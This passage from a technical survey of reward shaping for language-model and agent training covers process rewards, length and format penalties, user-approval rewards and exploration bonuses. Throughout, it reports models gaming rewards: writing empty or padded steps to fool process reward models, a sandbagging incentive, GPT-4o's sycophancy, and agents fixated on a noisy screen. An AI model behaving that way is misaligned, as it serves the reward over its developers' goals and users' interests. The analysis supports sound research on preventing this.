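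In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed training collapse to summing the step scores. They trained three Qwen2.5 models with PURE, a method that gives a response the score of its worst step. In practice, they weighted the scores so heavily towards the lowest one that their sum was close to the minimum. With unweighted sums, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training.

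| Reward during training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Best average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5 |
| Right answers only | 48.3 |
| Worst-step score only | 49.3 |
| Worst-step score, plus right answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

These scores are from the best saved checkpoint, so the third row does not show the sharp fall in real accuracy at step 270. The reward in that run had no checker, which made the process reward model the whole objective, and its scores rose as accuracy fell.

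Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models exploited process rewards:

- With summed scores, the model wrote preliminary thinking, which scored well, and never solved the problem.
- With a baseline subtracted at every step, it put everything into one enormous step. A baseline of 0.2 per step costs a ten-step response 2.0 and a one-step response 0.2, so this baseline changes the objective, unlike one subtracted once per response.
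- With the worst-step score alone, it wrote "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right and gave such a step a high score without knowing that no solution would follow.

The worst-step rule scores a response by its lowest step reward. Adding a step can never raise that score, so the rule still favors very short responses. Including some checked answers in training helps but doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in a Qwen2.5-7B run that used both kinds of reward, the checker began accepting long, repetitive responses as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

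The next table applies each reward rule to the same two responses. It assumes a score of 0.5 for the prompt alone and a Clip threshold of 0.7. The row with logarithms follows *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the log of the step's probability as its reward.

| What the steps earn | Total for three steps at 0.8 | Total for ten steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The score | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| The log of the score | −0.67 | −5.11 |
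| Clip | 0 | −1.0 |
| Delta | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The worst step's score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Change in score | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Change in score, with zero at the end | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Only the last rule preserves the optimum for every base reward. Taking logs turns a strong preference for long responses into a strong preference for short ones, without changing the reward model.

### Crediting a step with what follows it

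Step-by-step rewards that add up to the same total as the original reward leave the objective unchanged, but the training updates must also optimize that total. Most algorithms credit each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, on the assumption that a step cannot affect earlier rewards. This is valid when each reward depends only on the text written so far.

Delta breaks that condition because it subtracts step 5's score from the reward at step 4, so step 5 affects a reward that arrived before it. The usual rule leaves this deduction out of step 5's credit, which is then its own score plus the correctness of the answer. Gao and colleagues count it as an advantage that later scores don't affect this credit. But crediting steps this way also pushes every step towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even though only the first step's score affects the total.

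Redistributing a fixed final score over the tokens, as Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises the same difficulty. Suppose a reward model scores a finished response 0.9, and the developer assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at three points in the text instead of 0.9 at the end. Any split preserves the optimum as long as the shares add up to the original score. But each share depends on a score that later text helped to determine. If the developer assigns the whole 0.9 to the first token, no reward follows the other tokens, and the model learns nothing about them under the usual rule. Crediting every token with the full total would fix this but also undo the redistribution.

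A developer can also redistribute a penalty. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) spreads a response's length penalty over its steps according to how much each step raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Even if a split keeps the total the same, the penalty still changes the objective.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that the reward for a step should be the change it makes in the chance of solving the problem. They measure this chance by how often another model, called the prover, succeeds when it continues from a given point in the solution. The chance is a value, and the change is the step's advantage. A step that lowers the chance from 0.55 to 0.50 has a higher value than one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40, but only the second makes progress.

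Over a whole response, the changes in the prover's success rate add up to the final result minus its success rate on the bare prompt. If that initial rate is 0.3, a right response receives 0.7 and a wrong one −0.3. For a given prompt, the total depends only on whether the response is correct, so adding it to the base reward counts that reward twice and leaves the optimum unchanged. Rewarding each step with the prover's success rate after that step, called its value, would instead encourage padding. A strong prover succeeds almost every time even after a step that merely restates the question, so each restatement would receive nearly a full point. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question.

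Counting the base reward twice would teach the model nothing new, and the benefit comes from the update. The update credits each step with the trained model's own chance of success from there, plus α times that step's progress under the prover, and leaves out the progress of later steps. Suppose the trained model succeeds 30% of the time after step A and 20% after step B, while the prover's chance of success is unchanged by A and rises by 0.2 after B. With α = 1, A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.40. The update therefore favours B, even though the trained model currently does worse from there, because the prover's results suggest that B is a useful step. The equal-total rule doesn't cover this update. Setlur and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on the improvement from one idealised update. The bound is larger when the prover separates good steps from bad ones and smaller when its results conflict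 strongly with the trained model's.

The prover has to be a different policy from the model being trained, because otherwise the extra term only rescales the ordinary update. A prover that is too strong also fails, because it succeeds almost equally often from better and worse steps. For example, a prover might sample K solutions and keep a correct one if it finds any. If a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time from one step and 40% from another, this prover succeeds 59% and 87% of the time with K = 4, but more than 99.9% of the time from both steps with K = 32.

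In the experiments, progress rewards raised the accuracy of Gemma 2B and 9B by more than 7 percentage points over training with a learned outcome reward alone, and training required about a sixth as many samples. The 2B model was the best prover for both, even though the trained models soon surpassed it.

### Recent proofs of invariance

Papers that use the shaping theorem for language models differ in how much they claim. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call by how much it improves the answer the model would give if it stopped there. It proves invariance for a potential that is zero at the end, but calls the proof a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end guarantee because GRPO rescales the rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes step rewards from a proof checker. It uses the theorem as a guide to what makes a good reward and claims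 no formal guarantee.

In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to score how well organised and economical a chain of reasoning is, and convert the score to a number q between 0 and 1. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.8 + 0.2q for a right one. They present a theorem that this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

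The proof does not support that claim. It uses the quality score q as a potential and sums the differences between steps, so the bonus equals the score of the finished response. The theorem requires this final potential to be zero, which would eliminate the bonus. Two correct responses with q = 0.9 and q = 0.5 both receive 1 under the base objective but 0.98 and 0.90 with the bonus, so only the first can remain optimal.

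The weaker guarantee does hold, since every right response earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0. A model that can solve every problem will still do so. But a limited model might lose accuracy, because a policy that is right 80% of the time with q = 0.9 earns 0.784, more than the 0.738 earned by one that is right 90% of the time with q = 0.1. In practice the bias seems to have helped. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy in mathematics was 46.0%, compared with 44.0% for training on right answers alone.

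In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the optimum to encourage shorter reasoning. At several points in a response, they make the model answer immediately a few times and use the share of correct answers as the potential. A segment of reasoning that moves the potential from Φ to Φ′ earns γΦ′ − Φ, where γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. Raising the potential from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.20 in a very short segment and 0.13 in a long one.

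Ai and colleagues' potential isn't zero at the end of a response, and even if it were, their varying γ would keep the shaping rewards from cancelling exactly. They therefore prove only that any right response earns a higher total than any wrong one, provided the shaping weight is below 0.5. They use 0.3, which gives right responses at least 0.7 and wrong ones at most 0.3. The proof holds for totals, but the update credits each segment only with the final outcome and its own shaping reward, so it doesn't follow those totals exactly. Compared with GRPO, their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.1% to 54.7% and shortened its average response from 6,111 tokens to 4,165. Lowering the floor on γ to 0.7 made performance collapse. At that setting, a long segment that finishes the problem is penalized, because raising the potential from 7/8 to 1 earns 0.7 − 0.875 = −0.175.

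The same paper criticises an earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, which gives each segment a bonus equal to the final outcome minus the current potential. The sum of these bonuses does not telescope, although Ai and colleagues say it does, because each potential appears only once, with a minus sign, and nothing cancels. A correct response that passes through potentials of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 receives a total bonus of 1.5, while one that passes through 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 receives 2.3. The model can therefore get a larger total bonus by letting the potential fall before it reaches the right answer, a risk the paper identifies as sandbagging.

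*Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shaping scheme that does meet the terminal condition, but does not test it in reinforcement learning. Its model predicts how much text remains, on a scale from −1 (a great deal) to 0 (none), and the scheme sets the potential to exactly 0 at the end token. All responses to a prompt therefore get the same discounted total of shaping rewards. The paper recommends freezing the predictor during training, but the totals stay equal as long as the same version scores every response to a prompt in a given batch.

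Their proof assumes matching discount factors, however, and undiscounted training would repeat the coding mistake from the two-state loop. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a paper on navigation, gives the sum of the shaping rewards γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in that case:

Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + … + Φ(s_T)].

The length model's potentials are negative before the end, so the last term adds reward for every extra token. When the predictions are accurate, this added reward averages 1 − γ per token. With γ = 0.999 and a shaping weight of 1, an extra 1,000 tokens add about 1.0 to the reward, as much as a correct answer does, so a potential meant to reward getting closer to the end would favour long responses. Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward fixes this without changing the trained predictor, because every response then gets the same total, −Φ(s₀).

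## Added rewards for length, format, style and user approval

Step rewards can cancel out over a whole response. Many other rewards that developers add are scores for the finished response, such as a deduction for length or a bonus for using the right tags, and nothing cancels them. The usual form is a weighted sum:

total reward = R(x, y) + w₁g₁(x, y) + w₂g₂(x, y) + …

Here R is the base reward, each g scores one feature of response y to prompt x, and the developer chooses each weight w. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), for example, uses a sum with separate weights for correctness, length and formatting. By the equal-total rule, an added term preserves the optimum for every base reward only if it gives all responses to a prompt the same score, so a length penalty that met this condition would have no effect.

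A length penalty determines how much accuracy extra tokens must add to increase the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.1. A response that is 3,000 tokens longer loses 0.3, so it must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.3 to score higher on average. A policy that is right half the time with 2,000 tokens averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. A policy that is right 75% of the time with 5,000 tokens averages 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the less accurate policy scores higher.

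Under a length penalty, the best policy stops reasoning when the next token would raise the pass rate by less than the penalty for that token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, derives this stopping point by assuming that the benefit of extra reasoning decays exponentially. As an invented example, suppose the pass rate after ℓ thousand tokens is 0.8(1 − e^(−ℓ/2)), which approaches 80%. The best length is then 2 ln(0.4/penalty) thousand tokens, where the penalty is per thousand tokens.

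| Penalty per thousand tokens | Best length in tokens | Pass rate at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,400 | 78% |
| 0.05 | 4,200 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 60% |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0% |

At low weights, the penalty shifts the optimum by an amount the developer can calculate. At a weight of 0.4, it replaces the objective, because the best policy is then not to attempt the problem.

### When an added term only breaks ties

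If a checker gives 1 to right responses and 0 to wrong ones, every right response still scores higher than every wrong one as long as the total added reward varies by less than 1 between responses. A penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens meets this condition if the developer caps responses at 9,000 tokens, since no response can then lose more than 0.9.

Even when a penalty meets the condition, a model that can't always be right may give up accuracy. The penalty in the first example meets the condition under a 9,000-token cap, yet it results in a higher score for being right 50% of the time than for being right 75% of the time. The term is purely a tie-breaker only if the condition holds and the model can answer every prompt correctly.

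In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) study a reward of 0 for wrong answers and 1 − αf for right ones, where f rises with length from 0 to 1 and α is below 1. They prove that the best policy is always right and picks the shortest right response. The proof assumes that every prompt has at least one correct response the model could produce, and that the model can give any probabilities to the possible responses on each prompt, independently of the other prompts.

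When a model can't always be right, an added reward favors a less accurate policy if that policy gains more from the added reward than it loses in accuracy. Suppose the model can be right 82% of the time with 5,000 tokens or 80% of the time with 2,000. Any penalty above 0.0067 per thousand tokens gives the second policy a higher total reward. Developers seldom know these figures before training, so they can't tell in advance whether a weight is small enough.

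Arora and Zanette penalize length only in correct answers, which helps on hard prompts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every answer, right or wrong, loses 0.1 per thousand tokens. A 5,000-token attempt with a 10% chance of success then earns 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average, while giving up at once earns about 0. Under Arora and Zanette's reward, the same attempt always earns more on average than giving up. The model may still trade accuracy for brevity, just as a limited model could trade accuracy for the quality bonus in the previous section.

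### What length penalties cost in practice

Measured losses in accuracy range from one point to a collapse, and some penalties have raised accuracy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest loss in the table, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports the gain. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the length-prediction potential described earlier, give figures for a model that another team trained with a length penalty.

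| Study | Model and mathematics test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH | about 93%, 4,000 tokens | about 92%, 2,800 tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 60.0%, 6,595 tokens | 51.3%, 5,599 tokens |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens |
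| Nohara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 19.5%, over 12,000 tokens | 24.7%, about 6,600 tokens |

The first three rows use the model before this training as the baseline. The last row uses a model that had the same training without a length penalty. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy.

Lee and colleagues trained their model with GRPO and subtracted 0.3 × length/limit from the correctness reward. Because the deduction never exceeded 0.3, every right answer still outscored every wrong one, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Training on correctness alone kept accuracy at 88.8% and cut the average response to 4,091 tokens.

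Training seems to have moved the penalised model away from the optimum of its own reward, so a shift in the optimum doesn't explain this collapse. At step 400 the model was right 86.8% of the time with 3,279 tokens. Using the training limit of 8,192 tokens, that performance would earn a penalised reward of about 0.75, compared with about 0.66 for the final model. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from test scores.

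Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Their rewards then differ only because of length, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 whether the penalty's weight is 0.3 or 0.01. Arora and Zanette found the same problem in groups where every answer is right, so they left out the division. When they put it back, response length and accuracy both fell sharply.

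Lee and colleagues recommend applying length rewards only to right answers. In their tests, all eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six other methods. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) also found that rewarding brevity only in right answers gave higher accuracy and shorter responses than rewarding it in all answers. *OrderGrad* (2026) reports that output collapsed when GRPO was used with a penalty of 0.2 × length/limit on every response.

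The evidence against length penalties on wrong answers is weaker than it first appears, though. Lee and colleagues varied the weight on wrong answers in some runs, but their printed formula for those runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, the opposite of the pressure they describe. One of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed, ending at 59.6% accuracy, while the other ended at 84.4%. Nohara and colleagues got their best result with a penalty that also covers wrong answers, although that penalty is weaker on prompts the model rarely solves.

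Lee and colleagues' own method lowers the weight on length whenever accuracy drops by more than two points, and it compares each answer's length with the running average for correct answers. It scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, almost matching the original accuracy. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, accuracy still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

A length penalty can raise accuracy when length itself hurts accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained three models at many penalty strengths, and accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. As responses grew longer, the model's most frequent answer was correct on more problems, but individual answers varied more. A penalty could therefore help a developer who takes one answer per problem but hurt one who takes a majority vote. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) also reports better accuracy with fewer tokens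 after adding a length penalty, on a task with yes-or-no answers.

### Format and language

Format rewards tend to reduce accuracy less than length penalties do, because putting an answer in the right format seldom makes it wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model from the same project, whose reward was the sum of a correctness reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags.

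If correctness and format are each worth 1, a wrong answer in the right format ties with a right answer in the wrong format, so the tie-breaking condition fails. This does little damage because the model can maximize both rewards by giving a right answer in the right format, which earns 2. In *DeepDive* (2025), a search agent's score on a set of difficult browsing questions stayed near 8 without a strict format reward and was about 2 points higher with one.

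Rewards for language consistency involve more of a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. When the developers trained DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward ranges from 0 to 1, so it too can offset the full reward for a correct answer.

The developers tested the language consistency reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency steadily deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics results about the same but made coding results slightly worse, which the developers accepted because people prefer readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the effect on performance may differ at that scale.

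*Magistral* (2025), the report on another reasoning model, describes a smaller reward for the same purpose. The developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a classifier judged that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This bonus is too small to make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The developers report that the model followed the user's language with no loss on reasoning tasks.

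Removing a language reward can improve a model's performance on the base objective but miss the intended goal. When *Think Natively* (2025) removed this reward, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. A developer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the reward was harmful, even though users who asked in other languages would want answers in those languages.

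### The goblin habit

In the cases so far, developers knew which feature they were rewarding, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a reward that favoured a feature nobody had chosen. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but creature metaphors became more common again with GPT-5.4.

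The second rise led OpenAI to Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. In Nerdy's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, OpenAI asked for an enthusiastic and playful mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The developers wanted playful language in general, but the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

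This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't change which response was best under any other prompt. A model that could learn each prompt separately would have mentioned goblins more often only under the Nerdy prompt. But mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Such transfer is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

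Reusing the model's outputs could then make the habit part of the objective. Developers often select a model's responses as examples for later SFT. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model that learns from such data produces more creature words, and these can enter the next round of examples.

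OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding product.

OpenAI's evidence for transfer comes from observing its own training runs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, produced transfer in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small models on answers containing the word "goblin", always under the same system prompt, and then tested them under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned them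 in 60.1% and 50.5%.

Zhao and colleagues compared 15 training prompts and four habits, and found that habits generally spread less when the prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

Earlier training also affected how far the habit spread beyond one system prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the goblin habit under a particular prompt, the gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and others was 63.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.8 points when they had first taught the model the habit with no system prompt. This supports OpenAI's concern about reusing outputs, since examples in ordinary SFT data could make later habits spread more easily. The experiment used example answers instead of rewards, so it tests how a habit spreads but not how the Nerdy reward created one.

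### User approval and GPT-4o

The tie-breaking condition requires a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Rewards for general helpfulness have no such gap, because a reward model can give two responses scores as close as 0.71 and 0.70. Even an added term with a small weight can reverse some rankings.

Suppose a reward model gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a score for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the reward model has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply earns the higher total reward once w exceeds one third. The reward model still scores the honest reply 0.2 higher, but its scores now have less weight in the total.

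*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or a test that isolates the approval reward, so how much that reward contributed remains uncertain.

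OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Small user trials were favourable, but OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trials could favour the same agreeable behaviour that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and no evaluation measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI launched the update based on the user trials, a decision it later called wrong.

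### When the second goal is a real goal

Most of these terms reward something developers want. Long responses cost money and take time, readers need to follow the reasoning, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer with unlimited compute and perfectly stable training would still want answers in the user's language. Terms that would still be wanted under those conditions belong in the base objective. Treating a second goal as only a training aid causes problems, because developers then have no reason to decide how much of the first goal they would give up for it.

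*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explicitly ties the length penalty to an effort level from 1 to 100, which is stated in each training prompt. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the level rises. The algorithm compares each response only with others at the same effort level, so a short answer at low effort doesn't compete with a long one at high effort. A ceiling limits the total deduction, but once a response reaches it, further tokens add no penalty.

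On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 29,100 tokens to 86,100 and accuracy from 25.3% to 65.6%. On average, each extra thousand tokens raised the chance of a right answer by about 0.007. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, the penalty for the extra tokens would have been 5.7, more than five times the value of a right answer. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the same change in effort at least doubled the response length but raised accuracy by only 1.3 points. No single penalty per token suits both tests, so DeepSeek lets users of its public interface choose among three effort levels.

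## Bonuses for novelty and diversity

Most novelty bonuses shrink during training, whereas a length penalty usually keeps the same strength throughout. Developers use novelty bonuses when the base reward is rare. An agent that has never reached the goal receives 0 whatever it does, so its rewards give it no reason to prefer one direction over another. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states makes it search. Whether the bonus leaves the final objective unchanged depends largely on whether it fades.

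### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a table of visit counts. On its n-th visit to a state, the agent receives β/√n on top of the base reward, where β sets the bonus's strength. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

In the two-state loop from the section on potentials, endless looping was the best policy if the bonus for each arrival at B exceeded about 0.21. A bonus of 1/√n for the nth arrival falls below that level on the 23rd. From then on, going to the goal scores best, even if the bonus stops shrinking.

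The same reasoning works for any finite set of states. Let V(π) be a policy's expected base return and B(π) the bonus it would collect at the current counts. If π scores best on the sum and π* is best on the base reward alone, then

V(π) + B(π) ≥ V(π*) + B(π*) ≥ V(π*),

because bonuses are never negative. So π falls short of the best base return by at most B(π), the bonus it collects itself. Collecting the bonus also uses it up. With β = 1, a state pays 0.01 or more only on its first 10,000 visits. Once the states on the agent's path have passed that point, each step pays less than 0.01, and with γ = 0.9 all future bonuses together are worth less than 0.1.

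A state the agent has never visited still carries the full bonus. But if that bonus made a visit worthwhile, the best policy for the combined reward would go there, and the bonus would start to shrink. The argument therefore assumes that the agent keeps following the best policy for the combined reward, which real training only approximates. At any finite visit count, the bonus also favours the less visited of two equally good routes, so it preserves the optimum only in the limit of infinitely many visits.

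The count must also run over the whole of training, or the bonus won't fade as training goes on. Forbes and colleagues tested a bonus of α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current square and restarts in every episode. Suppose the goal, worth 1, is one step away, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. Waiting a step lowers the goal's discounted value by 0.005, but a second visit to the current square earns a bonus of 0.0125, a third 0.0083 and a fourth 0.00625. The best policy therefore delays reaching the goal in every episode, however long training lasts.

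### Curiosity and the noisy screen

Counting fails when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, as with camera images. Curiosity bonuses use prediction error instead. A second network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent's bonus equals the network's error. Familiar situations become predictable, so their bonus should fade.

A bonus for prediction error never fades if the agent keeps watching something random, so it can replace the objective. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random at every step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always has a squared error of 0.25. With γ = 0.9, watching the screen forever is worth 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5, so an agent offered a single reward of 1 for finishing its task does better to keep watching. With γ = 0.99, watching is worth 25. Basing the bonus on how often the agent has seen each exact image doesn't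 help, because a screen of 20 random black or white pixels has more than a million possible images, most of which the agent has never seen.

The problem also arises in practice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers put a screen of random images into a simulated maze and the agent stayed to watch it. The paper also cites a programmer who encountered a version of the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon.

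Random network distillation (RND) reduces this weakness. It passes each observation through a fixed network with random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce the output. The agent again receives the error as a bonus. Because the target is now a fixed function of what the agent has just observed, the second network can in principle learn it exactly and doesn't have to predict a future event. RND still changes behaviour. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND start taking risks near deadly skulls once they run out of new experiences that are easy to find.

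### Paying the bonus and taking it back

Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the method of Forbes and colleagues, adds the novelty bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 given three steps before the end requires a deduction of 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37. After discounting, the bonuses and the deduction add up to zero in every episode, so they cannot change which policy is best.

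The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on counts, curiosity or RND meet the second condition. Empowerment bonuses, which rate a state by how much the agent's future actions could influence what happens next, generally don't.

Because novelty bonuses are always positive, the deduction acts as a large penalty at the end of every episode, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the states where episodes end, including the goal. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final deduction both average zero.

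Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, lets the developer choose when to subtract each bonus. GRM must subtract every bonus exactly once in total, and never before adding it. The tested version subtracts each bonus D steps after adding it, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner. If D = 0, the bonus cancels immediately, and if D is longer than the episode, the method becomes PBIM. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* also proves that every potential-based reward that meets its condition for preserving the optimum can be written as a form of GRM.

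A bonus that always adds up to zero helps only while the agent has not yet learned to expect the deduction. A long delay before the deduction postpones that learning, but it also gives the agent more false expectations to unlearn.

Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Episodes stop after 640 steps. The table gives results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting in which the α/n bonus most often changes the best action.

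| Reward during training | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | did not converge | 634.8 |
| With the bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |
| GRM, D = 1, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

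The plain bonus made the task learnable, but the agent took about 26 more steps than with the best method. Both versions of PBIM have the same guarantee as GRM, but with one the agent still took 15 more steps than the best result, and with the other it never learned to reach the goal. The figures appear to come from one run per method with 16 parallel workers, so small differences mean little.

Plain RND did worse still in a cliff-walking task, where the agent must follow the edge of a cliff to a goal. Over 10 runs, agents with plain RND did not learn to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM matched the returns of agents with no bonus. The task needed no exploration bonus, so it tests only whether normalised PBIM prevents the harm.

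### Correcting the bonus through value estimates

PBIM and GRM make the total bonus the same whatever the agent does, which also discards useful information. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADOPS, which lets the total depend on the agent's actions and adjusts the bonus only when it would otherwise change which actions look better than average.

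ADOPS needs two learned value estimates, one for the base reward (E) and one for the bonus (I). V is the value of the current state under the agent's policy, and Q_E is the base value of the action it takes. F is the bonus for that action and s′ is the next state. The method computes

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F,

which is the amount by which the action's combined value falls short of the state's combined value. If the action is worse than average on the base reward (Q_E < V_E), ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

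Suppose a state has a base value of 0.6 and a bonus value of 0.2, for a combined value of 0.8. An action with a base value of 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.4 and leads to no further bonuses. Its combined value is 0.9, so it looks better than average. Ω is −0.1, and ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.3, which brings the combined value just below 0.8. If the original bonus had been 0.2, the action would already have looked worse than average and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

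The method doesn't require episodes or put any condition on the original bonus. Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing a single action would clearly improve it. Value estimates are least reliable early in training, so the researchers also tested a variant, ADOPES, that gradually raises the correction from zero to full strength.

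EIPO, a 2022 method based on constrained optimisation, controls the weight of the bonus instead. In its ideal form, the agent maximises the base reward plus the bonus, but only among policies that already achieve the best possible base return, so the bonus can only break ties. Because that best return is unknown during training, EIPO estimates it and adjusts the bonus's weight, raising it when the agent needs to explore and lowering it when it doesn't. Forbes and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the set of optimal policies stays unchanged, and that it requires additional networks.

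### Results in Montezuma's Revenge

Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are so rare that agents without an exploration bonus seldom find any. The 2025 paper compares five ways of keeping the bonus from changing the optimal policy, using agents trained with RND. One is Behboudian and colleagues' Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), adapted so that the weight of the bonus falls to zero halfway through training.

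| Method | Runs | Final score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | 1 per version | never scored |
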